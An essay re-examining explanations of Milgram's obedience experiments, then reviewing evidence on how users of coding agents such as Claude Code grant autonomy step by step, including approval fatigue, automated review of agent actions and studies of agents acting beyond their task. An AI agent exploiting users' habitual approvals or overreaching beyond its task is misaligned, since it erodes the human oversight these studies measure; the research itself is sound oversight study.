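The growing pressure in later conditions matters more. Perry found that in the condition with women, one of the last that Milgram ran, Williams insisted 26 times that one participant continue. The women obeyed at the same rate as the men in Experiment 5, but if Williams pressed them harder, they may have been more reluctant than the men. The same problem affects any comparison between an early condition and a late one.

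Perry, quoted in The Psychologist, thinks the sessions had more to do with "bullying and coercion" than with obedience. Kaposi disagrees in *‘Please continue’*. He writes that participants always quit as soon as they found the experimenter rude, but could not resist the pressure in his smallest remarks. Both descriptions may fit, since Williams stayed polite even when he would not accept a refusal. On Kaposi's view, the remarks worked a little like small steps, because each "please continue" was too mild to justify walking out.

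Dolan (2016), in *Analysis of audio recordings sheds new light on Stanley Milgram’s famous obedience*, notes that even the obedient participants in Hollander's recordings pushed back. *Milgram's obedience experiments* (2013) adds that participants could draw the experimenter into negotiating over whether to go on, which sometimes took him far from the script.

This is a problem for Gilbert's idea that no single increase gave people a reason to stop, because some people on the recordings found a reason and said so, and Williams, the experimenter, then persuaded them to continue. They had trouble getting him to accept a refusal. Small steps could have helped him, because it is easier to press someone for just one more shock than for a large increase, but we can't tell from the recordings how much was due to the size of the requests and how much to his persistence.

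Smeulers attributes more of the obedience to the small steps. Milgram raised the number of switches on his machine from 12 to 30 while he was designing a situation in which most people would obey, and she thinks the smaller increments were probably one of the main reasons for his results. If 12 switches had covered the same 450 volts evenly, each would have added 37.5 volts, and Baker, who refuses any jump of more than 30 volts, would never have started. The change suggests that Milgram expected smaller steps to increase obedience, but it is poor evidence that they did, because he never ran the official experiment with 12 switches and was also improving the machine, the actors and the procedure over the same period.

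### The memory test falls apart

David Kaposi and David Sumeghy examined whether participants followed the procedure that was supposed to justify the shocks. PsyPost reports that they used 136 complete recordings from four conditions close to the baseline. For every shock, they checked whether the teacher had carried out all five steps, from reading the question to giving the correct answer. They counted a violation if he skipped a step or performed it in a way that defeated its purpose, such as reading a question while the learner was screaming.

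No obedient participant followed the procedure from beginning to end, though all of them reliably pressed the switch. On average, they broke the procedure in 48.4% of their sequences, compared with 30.6% for participants who later refused. The obedient participants' most common violation was talking over the learner's screams.

The lack of an error-free full session is less surprising than it sounds. A teacher who gave all 30 shocks had 120 steps to complete, not counting pressing the switch. If he made a mistake on an average of one step in 50, he would have about a 9% chance of finishing without an error. At the same error rate, someone who quit after ten shocks would have about a 45% chance, so it is unsurprising that several of the people who refused made no errors.

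Session length also distorts the comparison between 48.4% and 30.6%. Violations were rare in both groups while the learner was quiet and much more common once he protested. Teachers who refused stopped sooner, so a smaller share of their sequences came after the protests began. If every teacher broke the rules in 10% of the first nine sequences and 65% of the rest, those who gave 30 shocks would average 48.5% and those who stopped after 14 would average about 30%. That is almost exactly the published gap, even though both groups in this example broke the rules at the same rates.

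The change within the obedient sessions is a more robust finding. Violations rose steeply as the learner's protests grew, and stayed high after he fell silent, when there were no more protests to talk over. Refusal rates may change over time only because some participants have left. The obedient participants stayed from the first shock to the last, so their behaviour did change. Some of the later violations were harmless, since failing to read out the right answer makes no difference to a learner who has stopped responding.

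Kaposi and Sumeghy conclude that the scientific setting had collapsed, leaving only unauthorised violence. The experimenter rarely corrected anyone or paused the session. They suggest that his silence was a form of coercion, because the stated rules no longer held but he still expected the shocks, so participants were less free to choose than they seemed. They acknowledge that recordings of behaviour give no direct evidence of motive. A teacher who read over the screams may have been anxious, forgetful or trying not to hear. Someone who wanted the ordeal to end quickly would also have rushed, and would sound the same on the recording.

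Two escalations matter for the small-steps account, and Milgram planned only one of them. The voltage rose by rule, but the teacher also stopped doing the things that connected each shock to a mistake. When the teacher talked over the learner, the learner, under the cover story, could not hear the question and was bound to fail and receive a stronger shock. A correct answer was supposed to spare the learner, and the teacher removed that check without anyone deciding that he should.

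The violations climbed fastest when the learner protested, so this second escalation was not a smooth series of small steps. Kaposi's *Milgram and Beyond* calls Milgram's design "a binary moral scenario", in which a person could only go on or refuse. Many people seem to have found a third way past a breakpoint, which was to keep pressing the switches but neglect the rest of the job. Milgram's measure counts them as fully obedient, and a person watching only the voltage would have thought the experiment was running as planned.

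An experiment could have settled whether the lapses helped people continue or were merely a sign of strain. In a randomly chosen half of the sessions, Williams could have corrected every skipped step and made the teacher wait for the screaming to stop before reading the next question. More refusals in those sessions could mean that the lapses had helped people continue, or that people refuse more when they have a few extra seconds to think, so a third group would need the same pauses without the corrections.

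## Were participants obeying orders or serving a cause?

By the later switches, many of Milgram's teachers were no longer running a proper memory test, yet they kept giving shocks. Milgram thought they had handed responsibility to the experimenter. The psychologists Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam argue that the teachers continued because they believed in the research. A third explanation is that many wanted to stop but dreaded saying so to the experimenter's face. The small steps would matter for a different reason under each explanation.

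### What engaged followership predicts

Reicher and Haslam's theory of engaged followership tries to explain whether a teacher heeds the experimenter urging him on or the learner asking him to stop. He may identify with the experimenter as a representative of science, or with the learner as an ordinary member of the public like himself. Identifying with someone means feeling part of the same group and sharing its aims. A teacher can dislike the experimenter personally and still identify with what he represents.

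The more a teacher identifies with the science, the further he should go, and the more he identifies with the learner, the sooner he should stop. The best predictor should be the difference between these two levels of identification, which the researchers write as iE − iL.

In Milgram's agentic state, by contrast, a person concentrates on the authority and loses sight of what he is doing to the victim. An engaged follower knows that he is hurting someone and thinks it is worthwhile, even if he has reservations. *Contesting the "Nature" Of Conformity* (Haslam and Reicher, 2012) extends the idea of engaged followership to tyranny, suggesting that it may depend on people identifying with leaders who present vicious acts as virtuous.

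The two theories differ most clearly in what they predict about orders. A person in an agentic state should obey a firm order at least as readily as a polite request. An engaged follower should respond to a reminder of the scientific purpose, but an order may put him off because he had thought of himself as a partner and is now being treated as a subordinate.

Milgram sometimes reasoned along similar lines. Russell (2014), in *Stanley Milgram’s Obedience to Authority “Relationship” Condition*, quotes a March 1962 note in which Milgram wrote that the learner "acquires a face" as he is brought closer to the teacher. Milgram also remarked in his notebooks that people had come to the laboratory to contribute to science, not to form a relationship with the learner.

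### Estimating identification from Milgram's descriptions

Reicher, Haslam and Joanne Smith published the first test in 2012. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Social Identification, Not Obedience, Might Motivate Unspeakable Acts*, they objected that the usual explanation could not account for when and why people refused. They gave raters Milgram's descriptions of his conditions and asked how much each would lead a teacher to identify with the experimenter and with the learner. Haslam and colleagues report that obedience correlated strongly with both ratings. It was higher where raters expected more identification with the experimenter and lower where they expected more with the learner.

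These ratings are guesses, made half a century later, about how people would have felt. Some raters were experts in social psychology, who probably knew how Milgram's best-known conditions had turned out. The conditions also differed in ways other than identification. For example, moving the learner into the same room may strengthen the teacher's bond with him, but it also makes his pain harder to ignore.

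Grzyb and Dolinski argue that the ratings contradict the theory. For Experiment 5, the experts estimated that teachers would identify more with the learner than with the experimenter, so most teachers should have refused. Instead, it had one of the highest obedience rates. (They give it as 62.5%, which is the figure for Experiment 2. In Experiment 5 it was 65%.)

This is a good objection to a strict version of the theory, in which a teacher obeys only if he identifies more with the experimenter than with the learner. The 2012 study tested a looser version, in which obedience rises as teachers identify more with the experimenter relative to the learner. Suppose raters put the learner three points ahead in one condition, one point ahead in another and level in a third, and obedience was 20%, 60% and 80%. The correlation would be perfect, even though the experimenter never came out ahead. But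 the looser version cannot explain why about two thirds of the teachers in Experiment 5 obeyed, rather than a fifth.

### Did people disobey the only direct order?

Only the last of Milgram's four prods, "You have no other choice, you must go on", is plainly an order. Reicher and Haslam wrote in 2011 that whether people obey it is "decisive" for any claim that the experiments show people following orders.

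Burger, with Girgis and Manning, examined what his participants did after each prod. Haslam, Reicher and Birney report in *Nothing by mere authority* that 64% continued after the first prod, 46% after the second, 10% after the third and nobody after the fourth. In *Obedience without orders*, Gibson (2019) reports a similar result for two of Milgram's own conditions. The experimenter used the fourth prod on 23 teachers, and only two gave any further shocks. One of them went on to 450 volts.

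The prod that most resembled an order almost always failed, but it also always came last, after the teacher had resisted the other three. Suppose that 14% of the people who balked would have refused whatever the experimenter said, and that every prod had a 74% chance of persuading each of the others. Then, of those who heard each prod, 64% would continue after the first, 46% after the second, 22% after the third and 7% after the fourth. The two assumed figures were chosen to match Burger's first two rates, but they also produce the steep fall afterwards, even though every prod is equally persuasive. The rate falls because, by the fourth prod, most of those still refusing are people whom nothing would persuade.

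Haslam, Reicher and Birney therefore gave each person only one of the four prods. They recruited 100 volunteers online for what they described as neuroscience research on how people associate words with images. The volunteers saw 30 photographs of groups of people and had to describe each group with one of five negative words. The first photograph showed the Ku Klux Klan and the last showed a family walking in a park, so the task became steadily more objectionable. Each prod went to a quarter of the volunteers, who read it after every answer and could then click to continue or stop.

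| Prod | Burger: continued after hearing it | Online study: average picture reached | Online study: finished all 30 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Please continue | 64% | 21.7 | 24% |
| 2. The experiment requires that you continue | 46% | 26.9 | 64% |
| 3. It is absolutely essential that you continue | 10% | 23.0 | 56% |
| 4. You have no other choice, you must continue | 0% | 19.5 | 44% |

The second prod, which appeals to the needs of the experiment, did best, as the theory predicts. People who received it got significantly further on average than those who received the first or the fourth. The evidence that orders backfire is weaker. More people finished after the order (11 of 25) than after "Please continue" (6 of 25), and the gap between the order and the second prod (11 against 16 of 25) could easily be due to chance. Across the four prods, the correlation between how much a prod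 resembled an order and whether people finished was only 0.05.

The study also can't show that the appeal to science made the second prod work. Independent raters had scored each prod on how far it referred to the needs of science and how far it gave a reason for continuing, and the two scores were perfectly correlated across the four prods. People may simply go on more readily when someone gives them a reason. The volunteers' identification with the researchers or with science also didn't differ significantly between the four groups, though only 68 of the 100 volunteers answered those questions.

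Grzyb and Dolinski go further and dismiss the study as unrelated to Milgram's. Its volunteers hurt nobody, faced no moral dilemma and had no authority pressing them. Haslam and colleagues acknowledge that it lacked the drama of the original and had no learner asking people to stop. The study is still useful evidence about the wording of requests, but weak evidence about how people behave when they can hear a man screaming in the next room.

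### A broken promise, or an order?

Grzyb and Dolinski have their own explanation for the failure of the fourth prod. Participants had heard at the start that they could withdraw at any time, so the experimenter broke a promise by saying "You have no other choice," and many rebelled. They add that a polite request from someone in authority can sound like a command, which would explain why the milder prods worked on people in an agentic state.

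The explanation fits Burger's study better than Milgram's, because Burger's participants were told at least three times that they could leave. Milgram's experimenter said that participants could keep the money whatever happened, which is not the same as saying they could leave, and Russell lists the denial of a right to withdraw among the early ethical criticisms. However, Milgram's teachers had signed a form stating that they were taking part of their own free will, and some of them rejected the fourth prod on those grounds. The contradiction was even clearer in the online study, where the statement that participants had no choice appeared just above a button for stopping.

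The fourth prod is a poor test of whether people obey orders because it combines an order with a false statement, and people may have been reacting to the falsehood. A better test would compare a plain command, such as "Give the next shock", with a request made at the same point in the session.

Gibson objects to the whole argument because he thinks psychologists have defined obedience too narrowly by requiring a direct order. His example is a man in Experiment 4 who went to 450 volts without objecting. When the learner refused to touch the plate and the experimenter told the man to push the learner's hand down, the man only asked whether he should repeat the same question. The experimenter never needed the stronger prods. Gibson concludes that they were a last resort, for when the unspoken demands of the situation had failed.

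If he is right, studying the prods shows how people who are already resisting respond to pressure, but little about why others never resisted. Milgram's conditions also provide good evidence that instructions mattered. In the pooled analysis by Nick Haslam (not the Haslam of engaged followership) and colleagues, the factor with the largest effect was whether anyone explicitly told the teacher to raise the shock. People may dislike being told they have no choice but still depend on someone to tell them what to do next.

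The evidence on responsibility is also mixed. Burger wrote in 2011 that few serious researchers still talked about an agentic state. Grzyb and Dolinski defend the idea but report a finding that only partly fits it. After his sessions, Milgram asked participants to divide responsibility for the learner's suffering between the learner, the experimenter and themselves. Those who had refused assigned most of it to themselves, as the theory predicts, but those who had obeyed to the end assigned only slightly more to the experimenter than to themselves. Grzyb and Dolinski point out that those who obeyed may have blamed themselves more afterwards than they had during the session.

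Burger's transcripts don't fit engaged followership well. Jarrett (2011) reports in *Rethinking Milgram's obedience studies* that participants who voiced more concern for the learner needed more prods but were just as likely to go on at 150 volts. If identifying with the learner leads people to refuse, those who worried about him aloud should have refused more often. But concern isn't quite the same as identification, and a difference in refusals might have appeared only at higher voltages. Participants who said they felt responsible, however, were more likely to stop.

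### Fourteen actors in Milgram's laboratory

Haslam, Reicher and Kathryn Millard restaged the experiments with professional actors, which let them ask people about identification right after a session that could go up to 450 volts. Seven actors went through a version of Experiment 5. Of the others, two had a learner who didn't protest, two had peers who rebelled, two had an absent experimenter, and one sat in the same room as the learner.

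All 14 actors went to at least 195 volts, and their average maximum was 301 volts. The average in Milgram's corresponding conditions was 345 volts, a difference that could be due to chance. The actors also tended to go further in the conditions where Milgram's participants had gone further (a correlation of 0.59).

Ten of the 14 actors heard the fourth prod, and nine of them stopped at once. One actor replied, "Everybody's got a choice, mate." So at most five of the 14 could have reached the last switch. Seven or eight would have reached it at Milgram's rates for the same mix of conditions.

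Afterwards, the actors rated from 0 to 10 how much their characters had identified with the experimenter and his scientific goals, and how much with the learner. The difference between the two ratings had a correlation of 0.56 with how far they had gone. With 14 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.84, so the relationship could be anywhere from negligible to very strong.

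Most of the support for engaged followership came from identification with the learner, which predicted stopping earlier (−0.59). Identification with the experimenter did not reliably predict going further (0.36). Almost any theory would predict that people who side with the learner stop sooner, but only engaged followership depends on people continuing because they share the experimenter's aims.

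The average rating was also higher for the learner (7.04) than for the experimenter (6.64), although these characters went to 301 volts on average. This is the pattern that Grzyb and Dolinski found so damaging in Experiment 5. Haslam and colleagues take the two high ratings as a sign that people are torn between the two men. This reasonably answers another objection from Grzyb and Dolinski, that participants were too distressed and hesitant to be committed followers, because someone who wants to help both men has good reason to be distressed.

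But the ratings came afterward, when an actor whose character had just walked out would naturally say the character was on the learner's side. Haslam and Reicher, who helped develop the theory, also conducted the interviews. The researchers acknowledge that the study was too small to have much statistical power.

### Glad to have helped

More evidence for engaged followership came from a box of cards in the Yale archive, which recorded participants' comments from a questionnaire Milgram sent them after the experiments ended. The American Scholar's *New Insight on a Famous Study* reports that 44% of respondents were "very glad" to have taken part and 64% had not been bothered by it at all since. One had disliked giving the shocks but "had complete confidence in the instructor". Others were pleased to have been of some small help. Haslam, Reicher and two colleagues concluded that participants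 were highly engaged in the science.

The questionnaire arrived with a report that explained the deception and why it had been necessary. Milgram also told participants that they had contributed to the first objective and scientific efforts to understand obedience. So their comments were about a study of obedience, but while pressing the switches they had believed it was a study of memory. Reicher himself told the magazine that people had been confused and even troubled until Milgram convinced them the cause was noble.

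The cards are therefore better evidence of how people came to terms with what they had done than of why they did it. They show how effectively an appeal to science can reassure people who think they have hurt someone. Interviews held minutes after the sessions, before Milgram had written to anyone, contain much less enthusiasm for science and far more assurances that the learner was unharmed.

In reply, supporters of engaged followership can point to a suggestion, cited by Birney, Reicher and colleagues in *Engaged followership and toxic science*, that people who identify with a group are more likely to trust its representatives. A teacher who assumed that a scientist would not let anyone come to harm could then count as an engaged follower without mentioning science. That may be true of some teachers, but trust doesn't require a shared cause, since airline passengers trust the pilot without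 caring about the airline.

### Changing the cause

If people continue because they believe in the cause, they should continue for longer when the cause seems better. Birney and colleagues tested this with the same 30 photographs. They told some participants that the study would advance neuroscience and others that it would advance social science. They expected the neuroscience group to continue for longer because neuroscience would seem more like real science.

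| Study | Participants analysed | Average pictures completed: neuroscience | Average pictures completed: social science | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 198 postgraduates | 22.8 | 18.1 | Clear difference |
| 2 | 396 of 520 recruited online | 27.5 | 25.8 | Small difference, but none when all 520 are included |
| 3 | 382 recruited online | About the same | About the same | No difference |

In Study 2 the researchers left out 124 people whose comments did not make it clear that they had understood the task. They had a good reason, since they had forgotten to require fluent English, but with everyone included, the groups were almost identical. In Study 3 they required fluency and found no difference. They suggest that people may have valued social science more than usual in December 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants did rate the two fields as equally important, though they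 still saw neuroscience as the "harder" science.

Birney and colleagues reasoned that if the pandemic had only blurred the contrast between the two fields, people who saw the study as more scientific should still have completed more pictures. They tested this in a fourth study, this time asking 306 people for their impressions. The correlation between how scientific the study seemed and how many pictures people completed was 0.01. Birney and colleagues emphasise indirect links. For instance, people who found the study more scientific were happier to have taken part, and happier people completed more pictures. But with an overall correlation of almost zero, these links don't show that making a study seem more scientific would make people complete more pictures.

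Grzyb, Doliński and colleagues (2025), in *Doubting the power of prestige*, varied the study's stated purpose in a laboratory, using an updated version of Burger's shortened procedure. They recruited people online and replaced the large shock machine with a small device connected to a computer. They held some sessions at a university and others elsewhere, and presented the study as either science or marketing. Neither the place nor the purpose significantly affected obedience, which was close to the level Milgram had found.

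This is the most direct evidence against the idea that people hurt the learner for the sake of science. It is consistent with Milgram's Bridgeport condition, which supporters of engaged followership often cite in their favour even though obedience did not reliably drop there. The new result is not decisive either, because compliance in this group's experiments is usually too high to reveal a modest effect.

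A follower might also identify with a marketing project. But if people commit to selling things as strongly as to advancing knowledge, the theory no longer helps predict which causes they will hurt others for. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that having a purpose matters more than whether the purpose is noble. For example, Caspar's volunteers refused less often when she gave them even a mundane reason for the shocks.

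### Fear of an open clash

Nestar Russell and a co-author, Künstler, proposed in 2024 that many teachers instead went on because stopping meant confronting the experimenter in person. A teacher who neither believed in the research nor felt like the experimenter's instrument might still have continued because he found it very hard to tell a polite man that he was leaving.

The main statistical evidence is Künstler's comparison of two groups of conditions. On average, 11.25% of people reached 450 volts in conditions where they could stop without a direct clash, compared with 54.61% in conditions where they could not. Grzyb and Dolinski, who summarise the comparison, do not list the conditions in each group, but four that fit the first group average exactly 11.25%.

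| Condition | Reached 450 volts | What else was different |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenter gave his orders by telephone | 22.5% | He was not there to reassure the teacher or watch over the learner |
| Teacher chose the shock level | 2.5% | Nobody asked for stronger shocks |
| Apparent fellow participant proposed the increases | 20% | The instructions came from someone without authority |
| Two experimenters disagreed | 0% | One of them told the teacher to stop |

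Other combinations of conditions would give the same average, so Künstler may have used a different list. The problem would remain, because Milgram never removed the need for a clash without changing something else. When two experimenters disagree, for example, the teacher can stop politely, but he has also just heard a scientist say he should stop. The four changes in the table also overlap with factors that Nick Haslam and colleagues found to lower obedience. The comparison is therefore badly confounded. Its statistical significance shows only that the two groups of conditions differ, not why.

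Obedience also varied when the need for a clash with the experimenter stayed constant. In Experiments 1 to 4, the teacher always had to defy an experimenter in the same room, yet obedience fell from 65% to 30% as the learner came closer. It was only 15% when the learner was a friend or relative. Fear of a clash with the experimenter can't explain these differences by itself, though a man who shocks his friend may expect a worse confrontation afterwards.

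The telephone condition is the best evidence for the confrontation account, because the orders stayed the same and only the experimenter's presence changed. The drop in obedience from 65% to 22.5% is far too large to be chance. But all three theories can explain it, since with the experimenter gone, a teacher may feel more responsible, identify less with the research or find it easier to refuse.

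The theories differ in how well they explain the teachers who secretly gave weaker shocks than the experimenter had ordered. An engaged follower would be unlikely to falsify the data of a study he believed in, and a mere instrument of the experimenter would have followed the order. Someone who wanted to spare the learner without arguing with the experimenter would do this. Only a few people in one condition did so, but not many other observations from Milgram's laboratory distinguish the theories so well.

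Fear of confrontation does not fully explain obedience. Orders roughly doubled the number of shocks that Caspar's volunteers gave, even though the volunteers sat alone and could refuse by pressing a different button. Orders can therefore work even when refusing doesn't mean confronting anyone, though this doesn't show that people would go to 450 volts without someone watching.

Milgram could have tested the confrontation account by adding a switch to the machine so that teachers could end the session at once without explaining why. The experimenter would have sat in the same place and given the same orders. If many more teachers had then stopped, this would have shown that the need to confront him had been keeping them there.

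### What the small steps would do

None of this research compared small steps with large ones. Even the online studies used the same 30 photographs in the same order for everyone. The three theories still suggest different reasons why small steps might lead people to continue.

If Milgram was right about the agentic state, the small steps help weaken teachers' sense of responsibility. Teachers accept their role while the shocks are trivial and there is no harm to be responsible for. By the time the learner protests, they are used to thinking of the shocks as the experimenter's decision, and no single increase is large enough to make them reconsider. If so, reminding teachers that they would have to answer for any harm should lead more of them to stop, even if the steps stayed the same size.

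On the engaged followership account, small steps help to keep the shared purpose plausible. A mild shock for a wrong answer looks like a sensible part of a study of learning, and the next shock looks like more of the same. If the first request were for 450 volts, a teacher would wonder what kind of scientist he was helping. But Haslam, Reicher and Birney reject the idea that people slide helplessly down a slope. They compare doing something objectionable to "a mountain that has to be climbed with, and for, a purpose". In their online study, the photographs changed gradually, but 19 of the 25 people whose only prompt was "Please continue" quit before the last one, so small steps alone were not enough to keep most of them going.

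If people continue because of the purpose, they should stop when it disappears. In Milgram's laboratory it largely disappeared when the learner fell silent, yet few of the teachers who had got that far refused afterwards. Those who continued may have assumed that the experimenter had a purpose they did not understand, or the teachers who cared most about the purpose may have already left.

If participants mainly feared a confrontation, the small steps mattered because none of them gave the teacher a polite reason to stop. The learner's protests did give him one, which may be why so many refusals came just after them. On this account, a sudden jump of 100 volts would also have helped him leave, because he could have objected to the jump without explaining why he had agreed to everything before it.

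## What do people do when they can grant AI systems more autonomy step by step?

The best direct evidence comes from programmers who use coding agents, which are AI systems that write software and act on the user's computer, for example by running commands or changing files. In manual mode, an agent asks for permission before many of its actions. The user can approve that one action, tell the agent to stop asking about actions of that kind, or switch on automatic approval and answer no more requests. Users can therefore grant autonomy in small steps, and the companies that run the agents have records of these steps.

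### Automatic approval in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the most detailed figures. Anthropic, an AI company, analysed records of its own coding agent, Claude Code. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of their sessions. This share rose gradually with experience, to over 40% among people who had reached 750 sessions.

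At least four explanations fit these figures:

- Users trust the agent more because it has done good work.
- They are tired of permission requests and no longer want to read them.
- The mix of users has changed, because cautious people stopped using the tool and bolder ones stayed.
- Users feel committed by their earlier approvals, so refusing the next similar request would seem inconsistent.

Commitment is the only explanation that resembles how small steps are supposed to have made it hard for Milgram's teachers to stop. Anthropic favours trust as the explanation, but points out that Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, so some users may have wanted automatic approval all along and taken a while to change the setting.

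A change in the mix of users could explain more of the rise than it seems to. The figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time had averaged about five a day, so these users were not typical. Suppose 20% of newcomers always use automatic approval, the rest never do, and nobody ever changes. If the first group were 2.7 times as likely to reach 750 sessions, they would make up 40% of those who did. Following the same users from their first session to their 750th would show how many had changed.

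Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the agent's work from a user's message until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that people move from approving every action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. This counts against the idea that experienced users stop paying attention. But the largest share of interruptions, 32%, supplied missing technical information or corrections, and 17% came because the agent was slow or doing too much, so people can steer an agent closely without checking whether its actions are safe.

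The longest turns also grew. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic reasonably infers that better models were not the only cause, but users need time to discover that a model has improved, so trust based on performance would also rise smoothly. After mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter while the number of users doubled. Anthropic suspects that the new users were part of the reason.

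Other research suggests that the mix of users matters. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how much autonomy they gave their agents in 11 kinds of work. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in their answers, while differences between kinds of work explained only 2.1%. Schulz, in *The productivity impact of coding agents*, describes a study of tens of thousands of users of Cursor, another coding tool. Experienced developers wrote more plans before coding, and Anthropic notes that the same research found them more likely to accept the agent's code. Average approval will rise if more experienced developers take up a tool, even when no individual becomes more willing to approve.

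### What a 97% approval rate can show

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The figure was 93% in the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic believes many people click through the requests by reflex.

They may, but a careful person would also approve nearly everything if nearly every request were harmless. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, offers a rough comparison. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second AI agent that can answer Codex's permission requests in the user's place. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI, 720 needed approval, and the reviewing agent approved 713 (99%). That agent doesn't get tired, yet it approved a larger share than Claude Code's users did.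 A high approval rate alone is therefore poor evidence of carelessness. The comparison doesn't show that the users were careful, because the two products ask about different actions and the reviewing agent may be too lenient.

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to take single actions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. Plans also leave more room for disagreement, since users may reject a safe plan because they want the work done differently. Commitment to work they have already approved would produce the same difference, because a plan usually comes before the user has approved any of the work. If commitment is the reason, users should reject fewer of the plans they receive halfway through a job.

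Many people deliberately reduce the number of permission requests they receive. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a request, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off. Writing a rule takes a deliberate decision rather than a reflexive click, but people may still do it because they are tired of requests. Trębacz and colleagues say that frustrated Codex users switch to full access to get rid of requests, though they do not report how often users approve them.

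*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of incidents with AI agents, 80 of which involved automatic approval. Some of the users in those cases had accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. These reports can't be used to estimate how dangerous automatic approval is, because they leave out sessions where nothing went wrong.

When researchers ask developers directly, they find signs of both fatigue and trust. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. About a third of the 107 said they had become less careful with requests over time, and one interviewee said there was no way to go through them all. 57% said they were more likely to grant permission if they trusted the tool or its maker. Salerno and colleagues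 warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, since it may reflect fatigue. Surveys are less likely to detect commitment, because few people would say they approved something in order to be consistent with their earlier approvals.

Trust earned by good performance doesn't explain one survey result well. Wu and colleagues found that 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 70% among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, and 43% among the others. This difference remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. If people approved more because they had seen agents behave well, those who knew of failures should have been more careful. However, people who approve carelessly may also run into more incidents, and a survey taken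 at one time can't show which came first.

### The same reviewers over seven months

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) largely avoided the problem of a changing mix of users by following individuals. It studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pieces of code submitted by AI agents to public software projects between January and July 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving and 28% became less so.

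The researchers think fatigue or habit explains this better than trust does. Reviewers averaged 1.01 comments per review in the first tenth of their reviews and 0.79 in the last, and those whose approval rose most tended to cut their comments most. The median wait for a review also grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5, possibly because work was piling up.

But fewer comments are weak evidence of less careful reading. Better code would also lead to fewer comments and more approvals, even if every reviewer stayed equally careful. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of the code's quality, and the agents received updates during the study. They argue that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did. But each reviewer gains experience as time passes, so the two are hard to separate.

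General fatigue is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In the same projects, approval of code written by humans fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approval of the agents' code rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July. Tired reviewers should have become more lenient with both. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) analysed comments by the same 400 reviewers and found no steady decline in how long, varied, specific or constructive the comments were. Reviewers who had stopped reading carefully would probably have written vaguer comments. The paper also found that approval rose gradually, without sudden shifts, and trust, habit and commitment could all build up that way.

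### Experiments on repeated approval

Anthropic tested the attention of 1,053 paid testers while they worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more requests. Anthropic used these results to argue for automated review, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

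The fall from 17% to 5% may be due to fatigue, but testers who had seen 50 harmless requests in a row also had more reason to trust the agent and more past approvals to be consistent with. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the position of the dangerous request at random. If it did not, the testers who had already answered 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. About 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early in the session, when they had had little time to get tired or build up a history of approvals. They may have brought a habit of approving requests from other work, or cared less because the code was not their own.

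Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people who did not work in software. Each used one of three permission designs to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as answering emails and arranging a trip. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the assistant's task required.

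| Permission design | Average number of requests | Approved requests that went beyond the task |
|---|---|---|
| User decides on every action | 18.0 | 96 of 238 (40%) |
| Automated reviewer allows some actions and refers the rest to the user | 10.0 | 142 of 308 (46%) |
| User sets rules beforehand: allow, ask or never | 10.9 | 133 of 199 (67%) |

People who decided on every action approved the least, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the number of requests drove approval, although 18 requests may be too few to tire anyone. The third group's 67% is slightly misleading, because people who had chosen "never" for a kind of action did not see those requests. But counting the actions that the rules settled automatically, 60% of the unnecessary actions still went ahead in this group. Commitment to earlier approvals can't easily explain that, since these people had mostly asked for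 a chance to decide each time. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk.

*Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) reports an experiment in which delegation rose over repeated rounds. In each of seven rounds, 56 participants watched a short video, saw what they believed was an AI system's answer to a question about it, and rated their trust in the system. They then said whether, for a similar video, they would reject the system's help, use it but check the result, or delegate the task completely. They chose to check in 230 of the 392 cases and to delegate completely in only 48.

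Trust strongly predicted these choices, but at the same level of trust, the odds of choosing more delegation still rose by about 22% per round. The odds were about 3.3 times as high in the seventh round as in the first, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.1 to 9.3. Chiatti and colleagues say they can't tell whether learning, fatigue, habituation or growing familiarity caused the increase. Commitment could also explain it, as could changes in trust too small for a five-point scale to detect. Participants only said what they would do next time and never handed over a task.

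In *DoubleAgents* (2025), people used an AI system that helps organisers plan and send emails. With repeated use, their average self-rated reliance on it rose from 4.90 to 5.75 out of 7. They said they relied on it more because its behaviour had become more predictable. This suggests they had come to trust it, but people may give that explanation whatever the real cause.

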